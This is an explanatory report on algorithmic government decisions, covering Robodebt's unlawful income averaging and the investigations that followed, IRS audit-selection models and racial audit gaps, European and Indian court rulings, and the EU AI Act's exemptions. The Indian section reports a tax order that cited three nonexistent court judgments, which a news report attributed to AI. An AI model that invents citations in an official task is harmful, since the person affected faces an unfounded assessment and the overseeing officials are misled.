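Lawyers in Social Services first warned in late 2014, before the launch, that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015, Social Services told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, then removed every reference to averaging and to new legislation from a draft briefing for ministers. Social Services objected, and the final version did mention the need for legislation. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February 2015.

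Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anybody closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed in so short a time.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have stopped the scheme in 2017. After he opened an inquiry, Social Services obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who said averaging was permissible as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed its process to meet the concerns. In April he reported that the scheme's rules reflected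 the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years.

Some recipients won at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services recalculated those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz also concluded, in a draft opinion for Social Services, that averaging was unlawful. Social Services never asked for a final version.

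Two cases in the Federal Court ended the practice. A woman named Masterton brought the first, and Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady pay. In November, five years after the first warning, the government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy an official that a debt existed.

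### Refunds and two settlements

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose part of a class action by welfare recipients. The government then announced refunds. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

The larger sum probably includes the debts that people had already paid, so adding the two would count some money twice. Jones's *Fearful and forceless*, an opinion article on the news site Independent Australia, puts the averaged debts at a total of A$1.73 billion, raised against 433,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. If Jones's figure of 433,000 is right, the Prime Minister's count must include people who never received an averaged debt.

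The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, for A$112 million including legal costs. The claimants later challenged that settlement, relying on evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered about what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

### What the Royal Commission found

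Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared from the proposal. She rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and kept silent. Tudge, she found, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

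The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called on the government to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, to consider creating a body to audit them, and to restore a six-year time limit on debt recovery. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, says the government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, at least in principle.

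A Royal Commission cannot punish anyone. Holmes referred individuals to other bodies in a sealed chapter, so as not to prejudice later proceedings. The public did not officially learn the names of the six people she referred to the anti-corruption commission until March 2026.

### The cases against officials

The Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces the public service's code of conduct, finished its investigation first. In September 2024 it announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the code 97 times in total. It named two former department heads, Campbell and her successor Renée Leon. But it could penalize only people who still worked in the public service. Holmes had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former officials and to confirm that the commission could investigate former department heads.

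The anti-corruption commission decided in April 2024 not to investigate any of the six referrals because it said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. After complaints, the commission's inspector found that its head, Paul Brereton, had mishandled a declared conflict of interest involving one of the six. This was "officer misconduct" under the law, though it resulted from a mistake. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that all six should be investigated. Brereton took no part in the investigation.

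The table compares what Holmes alleged with what the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded on 11 March 2026.

| Person and post at the time | Royal Commission's referral | Anti-corruption finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Failed to inform Cabinet about averaging | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
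| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice, then overstated the case for averaging | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Helped to mislead Cabinet; stopped work on legal advice and a consultants' report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, social services minister | May have known the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

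The two inquiries disagree most sharply about Campbell. They differ over Morrison partly because of definitions, since he could have failed to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that the anti-corruption commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, and that he responded that ministers must be able to rely on what their departments tell them. That is a reasonable defence on technical details, but a weaker one for a minister who had signed a paper mentioning the need for legislation less than five weeks before the Cabinet committee met.

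Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation. The commission did not refer them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions they and others made during the investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial. Those admissions also weaken the original reason for refusing to investigate. The departments' documents mostly duplicated what the Royal Commission had already collected, but questioning people again produced new information.

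The commission questioned 39 witnesses in private. One reason it gave was that public hearings might prejudice a later prosecution. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion article, argues in reply that the anti-corruption body in New South Wales has held public hearings with politicians who were later convicted. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour, who led the investigation, could not have known that no prosecution would follow. But because the hearings were private, the public has to rely on her 445-page report to judge why four of the six did not act corruptly.

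## How the US Internal Revenue Service selects returns for audit

Unlike Robodebt's formula, the models of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) only help select returns for audit, and an auditor must then establish any debt. Selection still matters, because an audit can freeze a refund that a poor household needs for rent. The IRS audited only about one in 190 individual returns for tax year 2014, so how it ranks returns largely determines who is audited.

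### Scores built from random audits

Since 1969 the IRS has ranked individual returns with a score called the Discriminant Index Function (DIF). It derives the score from the National Research Program, in which examiners check a random sample of returns almost line by line. The IRS chooses returns for ordinary audits on suspicion, so it needs the random sample to learn how often taxpayers of every kind make mistakes, including those whose returns look unremarkable.

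In its general form, such a score is a weighted sum of entries on the return:

score = (weight 1 × entry 1) + (weight 2 × entry 2) + …

Statisticians set the weights in the DIF score so that returns that were corrected in random audits tend to score high and returns that were left unchanged tend to score low. The IRS keeps secret which entries on a return it uses and how it weights them. In the division for small businesses and the self-employed, about 29% of the field audits closed in fiscal year 2023 had started with a DIF score, though the share varies widely from year to year. Other audits start from fixed rules, tips or programmes that look for one type of error.

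The IRS has also tried using AI to choose returns for its research audits. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the agency had not finished documenting how these models draw the sample. Any flaw in that sample could affect later scores.

### Models that look for unusual entries

A model has replaced the human classifiers who decided which entries an auditor should question on the individual returns that DIF selects, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection Models* (2025).

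The model trains on nearly all the individual returns filed for a given year, rather than on past audits, and learns how the entries usually relate to each other. It then predicts an amount for each line and compares it with what the taxpayer reported. If a decorator reports $70,000 in sales and $30,000 in vehicle costs, but the model predicts $9,000 in vehicle costs, the $21,000 difference gives that line a high risk score. An examiner receives the return with its three highest-scoring lines, and can ignore those lines or add others.

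This method can detect new behaviour without waiting for audits to finish, but it can also flag entries that are unusual but correct, such as high vehicle costs for a decorator whose customers live far apart. It can also miss common errors. If most decorators overstated their vehicle costs, the model would learn to predict the inflated amount.

The IRS had good reasons to try a model, since different classifiers had reached different results on the same returns and classifying kept them from doing audits. The agency moved 14 classifiers to audit work and estimated that this could add about $26 million a year in tax assessments. That figure estimates what the additional auditors would find and does not measure whether the model chooses better issues than people did.

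People still classify company returns. Since March 2021, a similar model has scored corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million to find suitable cases for newly hired examiners. The people classifying the returns do not see the model's scores, so they cannot defer to them. For the largest partnerships, the agency started with 1,617 candidates for tax year 2021 and had chosen 82 high-risk returns for audit by April 2024. These partnerships held more than $10 billion in assets on average.

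### No adequate checks after launch

The IRS tested all three models before using them. It compared the individual model with human classifiers in a controlled pilot, and tried the corporate model on past audits. But in May 2025 TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found that the agency had no adequate process for checking whether the models in use worked better than the methods they replaced. A model that passed its test can become less accurate later, for example after a change in tax law.

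For individual returns, much of the necessary information already exists, because auditors list every correction when they close a case. The IRS could compare these corrections with the model's three suggestions, stop suggesting issues that never lead to a change, and add those that auditors keep finding on their own. However, the results arrive slowly. The model last ran on 2021 returns in February 2023, before most of the audits had ended. None of the partnership audits had closed by the time of the report, so nobody could yet tell whether the partnership model had found the right partnerships.

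The IRS agreed to use audit results to refine the models and measure their performance, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. The inspector general also recommended combining several algorithms, which the agency said it already did where appropriate. The inspector general still listed the recommendations as open in January 2026.

### What the model is told to look for

Even an accurate model can send auditors to the wrong people if it predicts the wrong thing. Suppose the IRS can audit one of two kinds of return:

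| | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 80% | 20% |
| Size of the error | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected recovery per audit | $800 | $4,000 |
| Recovery from 100 audits | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Audits out of 100 that find nothing | 20 | 80 |

A model designed to find errors selects A, while one designed to recover money selects B. The second model recovers five times as much money but leads to audits of four times as many honest people.

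The IRS piloted a model that would select individual returns for audit, not just the issues to examine. It found that using the model would bring in more tax per hour of audit work but also lead to more audits that ended with no change to the return. By May 2025, the agency had not decided whether to use it.

The choice also depends on what each audit costs. If auditing A costs $25 in staff time and auditing B costs $370, A brings in $32 for every dollar spent and B about $11. With $3,700, the agency could audit 148 returns like A and recover $118,400, or audit ten like B and recover $40,000. An agency that is short of staff but has plenty of returns like A therefore has a reason to choose them, even if its only goal is to recover money.

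In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) tested different criteria for selecting audits, using nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014 for which the true errors were known. When models predicted whether a return understated the tax by more than $200, the more flexible models were more accurate but selected fewer high-income and more middle-income taxpayers. Predicting the amount of the error instead shifted audits towards high-income taxpayers and found more understated tax. Selecting audits by the tax they found relative to staff costs concentrated them almost entirely on lower-income taxpayers.

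That last result depends on which costs are counted. Black and colleagues included only the auditors' time, not overheads such as legal fees. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, used the agency's internal accounts and estimated that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, compared with $5 for taxpayers in the lower half. Random audits also miss some evasion by the rich, so a model trained on them may underestimate evasion on high-income returns.

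### Higher audit rates for Black taxpayers

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers about their race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Their main data covered about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. They reported the same range when they published the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

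To estimate race, they used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the odds that a random taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, her surname twice as common, and her neighbourhood four times as common:

(12 ÷ 88) × 3 × 2 × 4 ≈ 3.3

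Odds of 3.3 to 1 mean a probability of about 77%. The calculation assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. The researchers therefore checked their estimates against the race North Carolina voters had reported when registering, in about 2.5 million matched records. The estimates were reasonably accurate.

They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts the taxpayer above as 77% of a Black taxpayer and 23% of a non-Black taxpayer, which blurs the two groups and understates the gap. For the second, they fitted a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities of being Black and compared its two ends. This overstates the gap, because even among Black taxpayers, those with higher estimated probabilities faced more audits. The true gap should lie between the two results, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage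 points. Data from six other states supported this reasoning, and returns from four other years between 2010 and 2018 showed similar gaps.

### How the gap arose without race as an input

Most of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit that the IRS pays to low-income workers even if they owe no tax. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than most other people, but this explains only part of the gap. Among claimants alone, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

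Software chose about three-quarters of the claimants whom the IRS audited, without an examiner reviewing the selection. The IRS designed the program to find people who claim credits they are not entitled to, rather than everyone who pays too little tax. Elzayn and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by simulating different selection methods on randomly audited claimants, keeping the number of audits the same. The table shows their lower estimate of the racial gap. "Perfect knowledge" means selecting people by the errors the random audits found.

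| Selection among EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, others | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not comparable |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Credit overclaims, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Total underpayment, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

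Changing the objective reversed the gap. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, perhaps partly because the rules do not let an unmarried person claim a partner's child, even if they support the child. These mistakes lead to large reductions in credits. The claimants who hid the most business income, by contrast, were disproportionately not Black. Some earned far too much for the credit and qualified only because they reported so little. A model that counts only false credits gives these cases too little weight, because most of the unpaid tax is on hidden income.

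Errors in prediction probably added to the gap, because it was larger than the objective would have produced with perfect knowledge of credit overclaims. The researchers found one possible source of error in the birth records that the IRS uses to check whether a child belongs to the taxpayer. Records for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked information about the father, so the software may fail to match a father to his own child.

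This differs from the choice between returns A and B. The researchers found that the racial gap depended on whether a model counted credits alone or all unpaid tax. They found no evidence that it depended on whether the model predicted the probability of a false credit or its size in dollars.

Claims with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 each to audit, compared with $23 for other claims. If the IRS looked for all unpaid tax, the average cost of auditing a claimant would rise from about $33 to $345, by the study's figures. The extra tax found would still far exceed the extra cost, but the audits would take more work, so the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants with the same staff.

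The IRS also had reasons to audit claims for the earned income tax credit (EITC). In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement to protect the credit's funding from House Republicans. The share of credit payments that were wrong in whole or part, including through honest mistakes, rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. But Congress does not require the IRS to put false credits ahead of other unpaid tax, so the agency could change this priority itself.

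The IRS has acknowledged the disparity and promised to re-examine its causes, according to *The IRS Finally Acknowledged that Racial Disparities in Taxpayer Audit Rates have Negatively Affected Black Taxpayers*, an opinion article reposted by Brown Watch. The IRS also planned to study whether it could audit more business income by mail, which would make those audits cheaper. The study's data end with returns for 2018, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed since.

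### Secret scores and the right to appeal

Taxpayers could not have discovered this gap from their own letters. The researchers needed millions of returns and confidential details of the selection process, some of which they are not allowed to publish. Section 6103 of the US tax code allows the Treasury to withhold its standards for selecting returns, and the data behind them, if it decides that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. The agency also keeps individual taxpayers' scores secret. In the public version of the inspector general's report, asterisks replace much of the description of how the models work and how they performed in tests.

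Some details are public. For example, the IRS uses records of births and child custody, and says it does not consider race or where a taxpayer lives. Keeping other details secret makes sense because taxpayers could use them to avoid an audit. If the decorator knew that vehicle costs above 20% of sales raised his score, he could claim 19%. This argument is weaker for a model's objective or its effects on different groups. Publishing audit rates by income and estimated race would tell an evader little about how to avoid detection.

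A taxpayer can appeal the result of an audit, but the dispute is about how much tax she owes. If she claimed a child she was not entitled to claim, she owes the money even if the software selected her because of a biased score. If her return was correct, a successful appeal cancels the bill but doesn't reveal why the IRS selected her. Countries differ on whether people have a right to that explanation.

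The appeal also comes late. About two-thirds of EITC audits take place before the IRS pays the refund, and nearly all are by mail. If a claimant doesn't reply, the IRS generally refuses the credit, even though some people who don't reply are entitled to it. Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. As in the Dutch benefits scandal, officials can end up treating a failure to reply as proof that the claim is invalid.

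### An incomplete list of 126 uses

In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed AI use across the IRS. It counted 126 active uses on the agency's internal list of June 2025, compared with the ten the IRS had reported in August 2022. Part of this increase comes from older uses being recorded late, since 84 of the 126 began after June 2022 and the other 42 were already under way by then. Based on these start dates, the number of uses roughly tripled in three years, not counting any that had ended by 2025.

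Of the IRS's 126 AI uses, 43 were for detecting fraud and checking tax compliance, and 18 of these were in operation. The IRS could keep 65 of the 126 off its public list because they were sensitive or were exempt research projects. A GAO supplement (2026) describes 57 uses that could be made public.

Even the internal list of AI tools was incomplete. It left out tools that the criminal investigation unit uses to gather online information for its cases, partly because officials did not realise that contractors' software counted. More than a quarter of the entries omitted the benefits the agency expected. One entry covered a model that staff had built to choose returns for research audits and that two other units now used to select people they suspected of underpaying. GAO wanted a separate entry for each use because the risks may differ. The IRS disagreed, saying the goals were similar. But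 research audits are meant to measure compliance, and a model built for that purpose may be unfair or inaccurate when used to find people who underpay.

Oversight also weakened in March 2025, when the IRS suspended its central reviews of AI projects in response to changing federal guidance. The team that maintained the list of projects lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, and stopped checking the quality of entries. In February 2026 a new policy restored expert reviews for "high-impact" uses, which include any AI that influences whether a taxpayer is audited. The IRS accepted all eight recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), including that it plan how to replace lost skills and measure what each project achieves. GAO listed all eight as open in April 2026 and expected an update in the autumn.

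### More AI and fewer auditors

The IRS argues that AI would improve selection, so that it audits fewer honest taxpayers and recovers more of the tax that others fail to pay. It estimates that taxpayers fail to pay $688 billion a year voluntarily and on time, of which $542 billion comes from underreporting. Nearly half of the audits selected using an older scoring system for corporate returns ended without any change. Such audits take up companies' time and keep examiners from more useful cases.

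Danny Werfel, who led the IRS from 2023 to 2025, told Money (2026) that AI can find patterns across many returns that staff could not previously see. He compared it to giving an IRS employee a chess computer to use against a tax evader. Werfel now advises a company that sells AI tax preparation. The inspector general found that the IRS could not readily demonstrate whether AI improves audits.

In February 2026 the trade publication Tax Notes reported that the IRS had paid Palantir $1.8 million to test three models for choosing cases. According to a document Tax Notes obtained, the IRS was using more than 100 business systems and 700 methods to find the most valuable audit, collection and investigation cases. A common platform might remove some duplication. It is unclear whether the agency will continue with Palantir's models.

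The IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff. It opened 205,000 audits in fiscal year 2025, down 39% from 335,000 the year before, according to Money. The cuts also affected people who build and run the models. The agency's research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and the chief technology officer's AI team stopped or suspended support for ten of its 11 projects. Officials also cancelled a contract for translation software without consulting the staff responsible for it.

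Better selection can make up for some of these losses if each remaining auditor gets more productive cases. But the IRS still needs auditors to examine a partnership's accounts and question its managers. One official in the research unit told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for ranking returns because it might no longer have the staff to audit them.

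## Court rulings on automated tax decisions

An American taxpayer can contest a tax bill in court but will not learn the score that led to the audit. In other countries, people have challenged in court a secret risk model, a tax authority's refusal to say whether it held information on its use of AI, and an assessment that cited judgments nobody could find. The challengers won all three cases, but none of the rulings settled what anyone owed.

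### A risk model the judges could not inspect

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch system that linked government records to find tax, benefit and labour fraud. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and others could ask the minister for social affairs to run a project, and they did so only in districts they considered problem areas. Staff linked the files under codes instead of names. People received points for each risk indicator that applied to them, and a total above the cut-off made them a potential hit. An analysis unit then decoded the hits, removed those it judged to be false positives and sent the rest to the agencies as risk reports.

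A risk report meant that somebody deserved investigation. The minister could keep it for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could request it, but nobody had to tell the person concerned.

Several civil rights groups sued the state in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The state replied that SyRI only compared existing records using a simple decision tree and did not learn by itself. It refused to disclose the model or the indicators because people could then adapt their behaviour. The Hague District Court wrote in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it therefore could not check whether the state's description was correct.

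The judges tested the law behind SyRI against Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere only as far as necessary. They accepted that fraud was costly enough to justify strong measures, and they did not oppose risk profiles in principle. But they objected that the law let the agencies combine 17 broad categories of data without prior independent review of each project, and that no outsider could verify the model. People could hardly defend themselves against a report without knowing what had produced it. The court also could not rule out that the model singled out people with low incomes or a migrant background. Staff checked for false positives, but this did not reassure the judges because how staff made the final selection was also secret.

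On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect on the successful claimants or the people whose interests they represented. The state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of those claimants.

The court rejected the claimants' request that the state disclose its risk models, because they could pursue disclosure in the administrative courts. It also rejected their request that the state destroy the data, because the request was too general. It left in place a separate provision that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud. A resident of one of the districts could already ask whether the register contained a report on him, but the ruling gave him no way to find out which indicators had produced it.

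### When a score counts as a decision

The claimants had also argued that a risk report was the kind of automated decision that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts. The Hague court did not decide that question, but it held that a report significantly affects a person's private life even if no investigation follows.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is allowed only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents.

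An authority could try to avoid this rule by having an official sign whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a related problem in a case about a private credit score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative rating from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

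In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks refused a loan in almost all cases in which the score was too low. The CJEU also reasoned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain the score and the bank did not know how it had been calculated. The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so the case went back to the German court.

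It is uncertain how far the SCHUFA ruling applies to tax offices. If an official glances at each refund claim a model flags and rejects 98 of every 100, the flag largely determines the result, as SCHUFA's score did. If she examines the files properly and rejects 50, it is much harder to argue that the model decided. The CJEU set no percentage. The gap in legal protection it described is also smaller when a tax office builds its own model, because the same office holds the score and makes the decision. But the risk that someone could evade Article 22 by calling a score mere preparation applies to tax offices too.

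A score that only selects people for a check is a harder case. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the model did not determine what reviewers found in a parent's documents, but some applicants waited months for their money, and a court could well regard that delay as a significant effect in itself.

Tax authorities also have more freedom than lenders to automate decisions, because parliaments can authorise them to do so. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as a purpose for which parliaments may give this authorisation. The CJEU held that any such law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. The law must also require sound statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination. In effect, Article 22 lets tax offices automate decisions if legislators first provide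 these protections.

When Article 22 applies, people also have a right to know that a decision is automated and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 probably doesn't cover an official who uses a chatbot to help draft a letter but decides the case herself. The recipient then has to find another way to ask whether she used AI.

### Asking the British tax authority about AI

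In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, whose company specialises in tax relief for research and development, sent a freedom-of-information request to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. The relief lowers a company's tax bill or results in a payment from the state. Elsbury asked how the team that checks these claims used language models, how it protected companies' confidential data, and what rules it had on human oversight.

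In January 2024, HMRC said that it held the information but that releasing it would harm tax collection, and it confirmed this after an internal review. In September, it told the Information Commissioner, the regulator handling Elsbury's complaint, that it should instead have refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. The Commissioner agreed, reasoning that ambiguity would make fraudsters less confident of success.

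Elsbury appealed and won, more than 19 months after his request. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal called the reversal untenable because HMRC had already confirmed twice that it held the information. The panel found no evidence that confirming or denying this would lead to more fraud. It said secrecy was adding to suspicion that officials used AI without permission, which could discourage honest companies from claiming relief. Elsbury said that some small firms were repaying relief of £5,000 to £10,000 because answering HMRC's letters would take too much time and money.

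The ruling is less convincing on whether HMRC used AI. Elsbury pointed to American spellings and long dashes in its letters, and to arguments that did not fit the facts of the claim. Word processors can introduce such spellings and dashes, and overworked officials could have written the arguments. The panel nevertheless found as a fact that the letters indicated the use of AI. Nobody had disputed Elsbury's evidence, and the Commissioner did not attend the hearing.

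The panel gave HMRC 35 working days to say whether it held each requested item and either supply it or give reasons for refusing. HMRC could still withhold every document. Withholding makes sense for documents on how HMRC detects fraud, but much less for those on using a chatbot to draft letters. The ruling did not change anything for companies that had already repaid their relief.

### Three judgments that did not exist

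The Indian company KMG Wires could challenge its tax assessment without knowing whether AI had played any part in it, because the mistakes were visible in the order itself. KMG had declared an income of 30.9 million rupees for the assessment year 2023–24. The National Faceless Assessment Centre, which handles tax files without meeting the taxpayer, made two additions that raised this ninefold:

30.9 million + 21.6 million (purchases) + 226.6 million (loans) = 279.1 million rupees

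The officer added the purchases, saying that the supplier had not answered an official notice, but the supplier had replied 19 days before the order with about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and other records. The officer based the second addition on the highest balance of the directors' loans to KMG. It included money already owed at the start of the year, which the officer justified by citing three court decisions that did not exist. KMG had received neither a warning of this addition nor the calculation behind it.

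In October 2025, the Bombay High Court cancelled a tax assessment, the demand for payment and a penalty notice. TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the order in full. The judges warned officials to verify results from AI before relying on them, but did not find that the officer had used AI. They wrote that the tax authority had to show where the decisions it cited came from. A news agency report on ThePrint called the citations AI-generated. That is a likely explanation, but the department admitted only that they were an error.

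KMG won because the officer had ignored evidence and denied it a hearing, which would have been unlawful even if the invented cases had not come from a chatbot. Taxpayers can therefore use ordinary procedural law against AI errors without having to prove how the mistake arose. But this also allowed the court to decide the case without establishing where the invented cases came from. The judges sent the file back for a new assessment by the end of 2025, with a personal hearing and at least seven days for KMG to respond to any judgments cited. They expressly made no finding on whether the additions were correct, so KMG could in principle receive the same bill again. They imposed no penalty on the officer and awarded no costs.

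The Delhi High Court later cited the case in *MS J M JAIN PROP SH JEETMAL CHORARIA versus UNION OF INDIA*. The court held that tax departments must verify every judgment they cite before issuing a notice or finalising an assessment, and must take full responsibility for any that AI has generated.

### Why the EU AI Act does not cover armies

Courts usually act after a person has been harmed and has found the means to sue. The EU's AI Act of 2024 aims to prevent the harm. Its strictest regulations apply to "high-risk" systems and require, among other things, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. An authority that uses a listed high-risk system to help make a decision about someone must generally tell that person, who can then ask what role the system played.

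Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes areas outside the scope of EU law and leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A European version of Lavender or Maven would therefore be exempt. If a police force later used the same software to search for suspects, the Act would apply to that use.

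Recital 24 of the EU's AI Act gives two reasons for exempting military AI. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the legislators considered international law the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The first reason is strong, because the EU cannot give itself powers that its members have not transferred. The second is weaker, because the law of war requires an attacker to verify the target but has no detailed rules on documenting a model or logging its output. The talks in Geneva might produce such rules for autonomous weapons, though not for decision-support systems. The exemption leaves each European government to decide what records its targeting software must keep, though it does not make any strike lawful.

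The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act in July 2026. It changed other parts of Article 2 but not the military exemption, and it postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the Act leaves out for tax offices

The exception for tax offices is much narrower. Under *Recital 59* of the European Union's AI Act, AI intended specifically for "administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities" should not count as a high-risk system used for law enforcement. These systems are still subject to the GDPR and the Act's bans on certain practices, and they could still be high-risk under another heading. The exception does not cover criminal investigations of tax fraud.

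| System | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Targeting software used only by an army | Exempt |
| Model that helps to grant or reclaim essential benefits | High-risk |
| Model that selects returns for an ordinary tax audit | Not high-risk as law enforcement |
| AI that assesses evidence in a criminal tax case | High-risk |
| Fixed formula, as in Robodebt | Probably not AI as the Act defines it |

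The last row follows from the Act's definition, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. Robodebt doesn't meet that definition because its programmers had written out every step.

Recital 59 justifies the strict rules for law enforcement by the imbalance of power, which can lead to surveillance, arrest or detention, but it gives no separate reason for the tax exception. The distinction has some logic, since an ordinary audit leads at worst to a bill and a fine. European Union legislators made a similar choice when they listed AI for credit scoring as high-risk but exempted systems that detect financial fraud.

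The objection is that the recital's other concerns apply equally to tax offices. The recital says that a badly trained or untested system may single people out unjustly, and that people struggle to challenge results they cannot understand. Dutch parents experienced both without being arrested. A model like theirs would now probably be high-risk under the AI Act, but only because it dealt with benefits. Once the postponed duties apply, an office that uses such a model to help reclaim a parent's childcare benefit will have to tell her so, but the Act will probably not require the tax office to tell her if it uses the same technique to select her tax return.

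## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

European data protection law, the AI Act and the Pentagon all rely on people to correct a machine's mistakes. In most of the cases so far, somebody looked at the software's proposal before any harm followed, but how much they could have noticed varied widely.

### Six checks compared

| Case and reviewer | What they saw | Time | Cost of refusing | Refusals counted? |
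|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender: intelligence officer | A name, and usually a recorded voice | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Superiors pressed for more targets | No public count |
| Minab: analysts, lawyers, planners, commanders | A classification of the site as military | Days for more than 1,000 targets | Unknown | No public count |
| Dutch childcare benefit: benefits official | The application and the parent's papers, usually not the score | No known limit; some applicants waited months | None known | In effect: 30–40% of selections led to no cut |
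| Robodebt after early 2017: government officer | Averaged income | Unknown | Departing from instructions | No public count |
| IRS returns ranked by DIF score: examiner | The return, with three lines flagged | No known limit | None known; examiners may ignore the flags | Auditors recorded corrections, but the IRS had no adequate process for comparing them with the flags |
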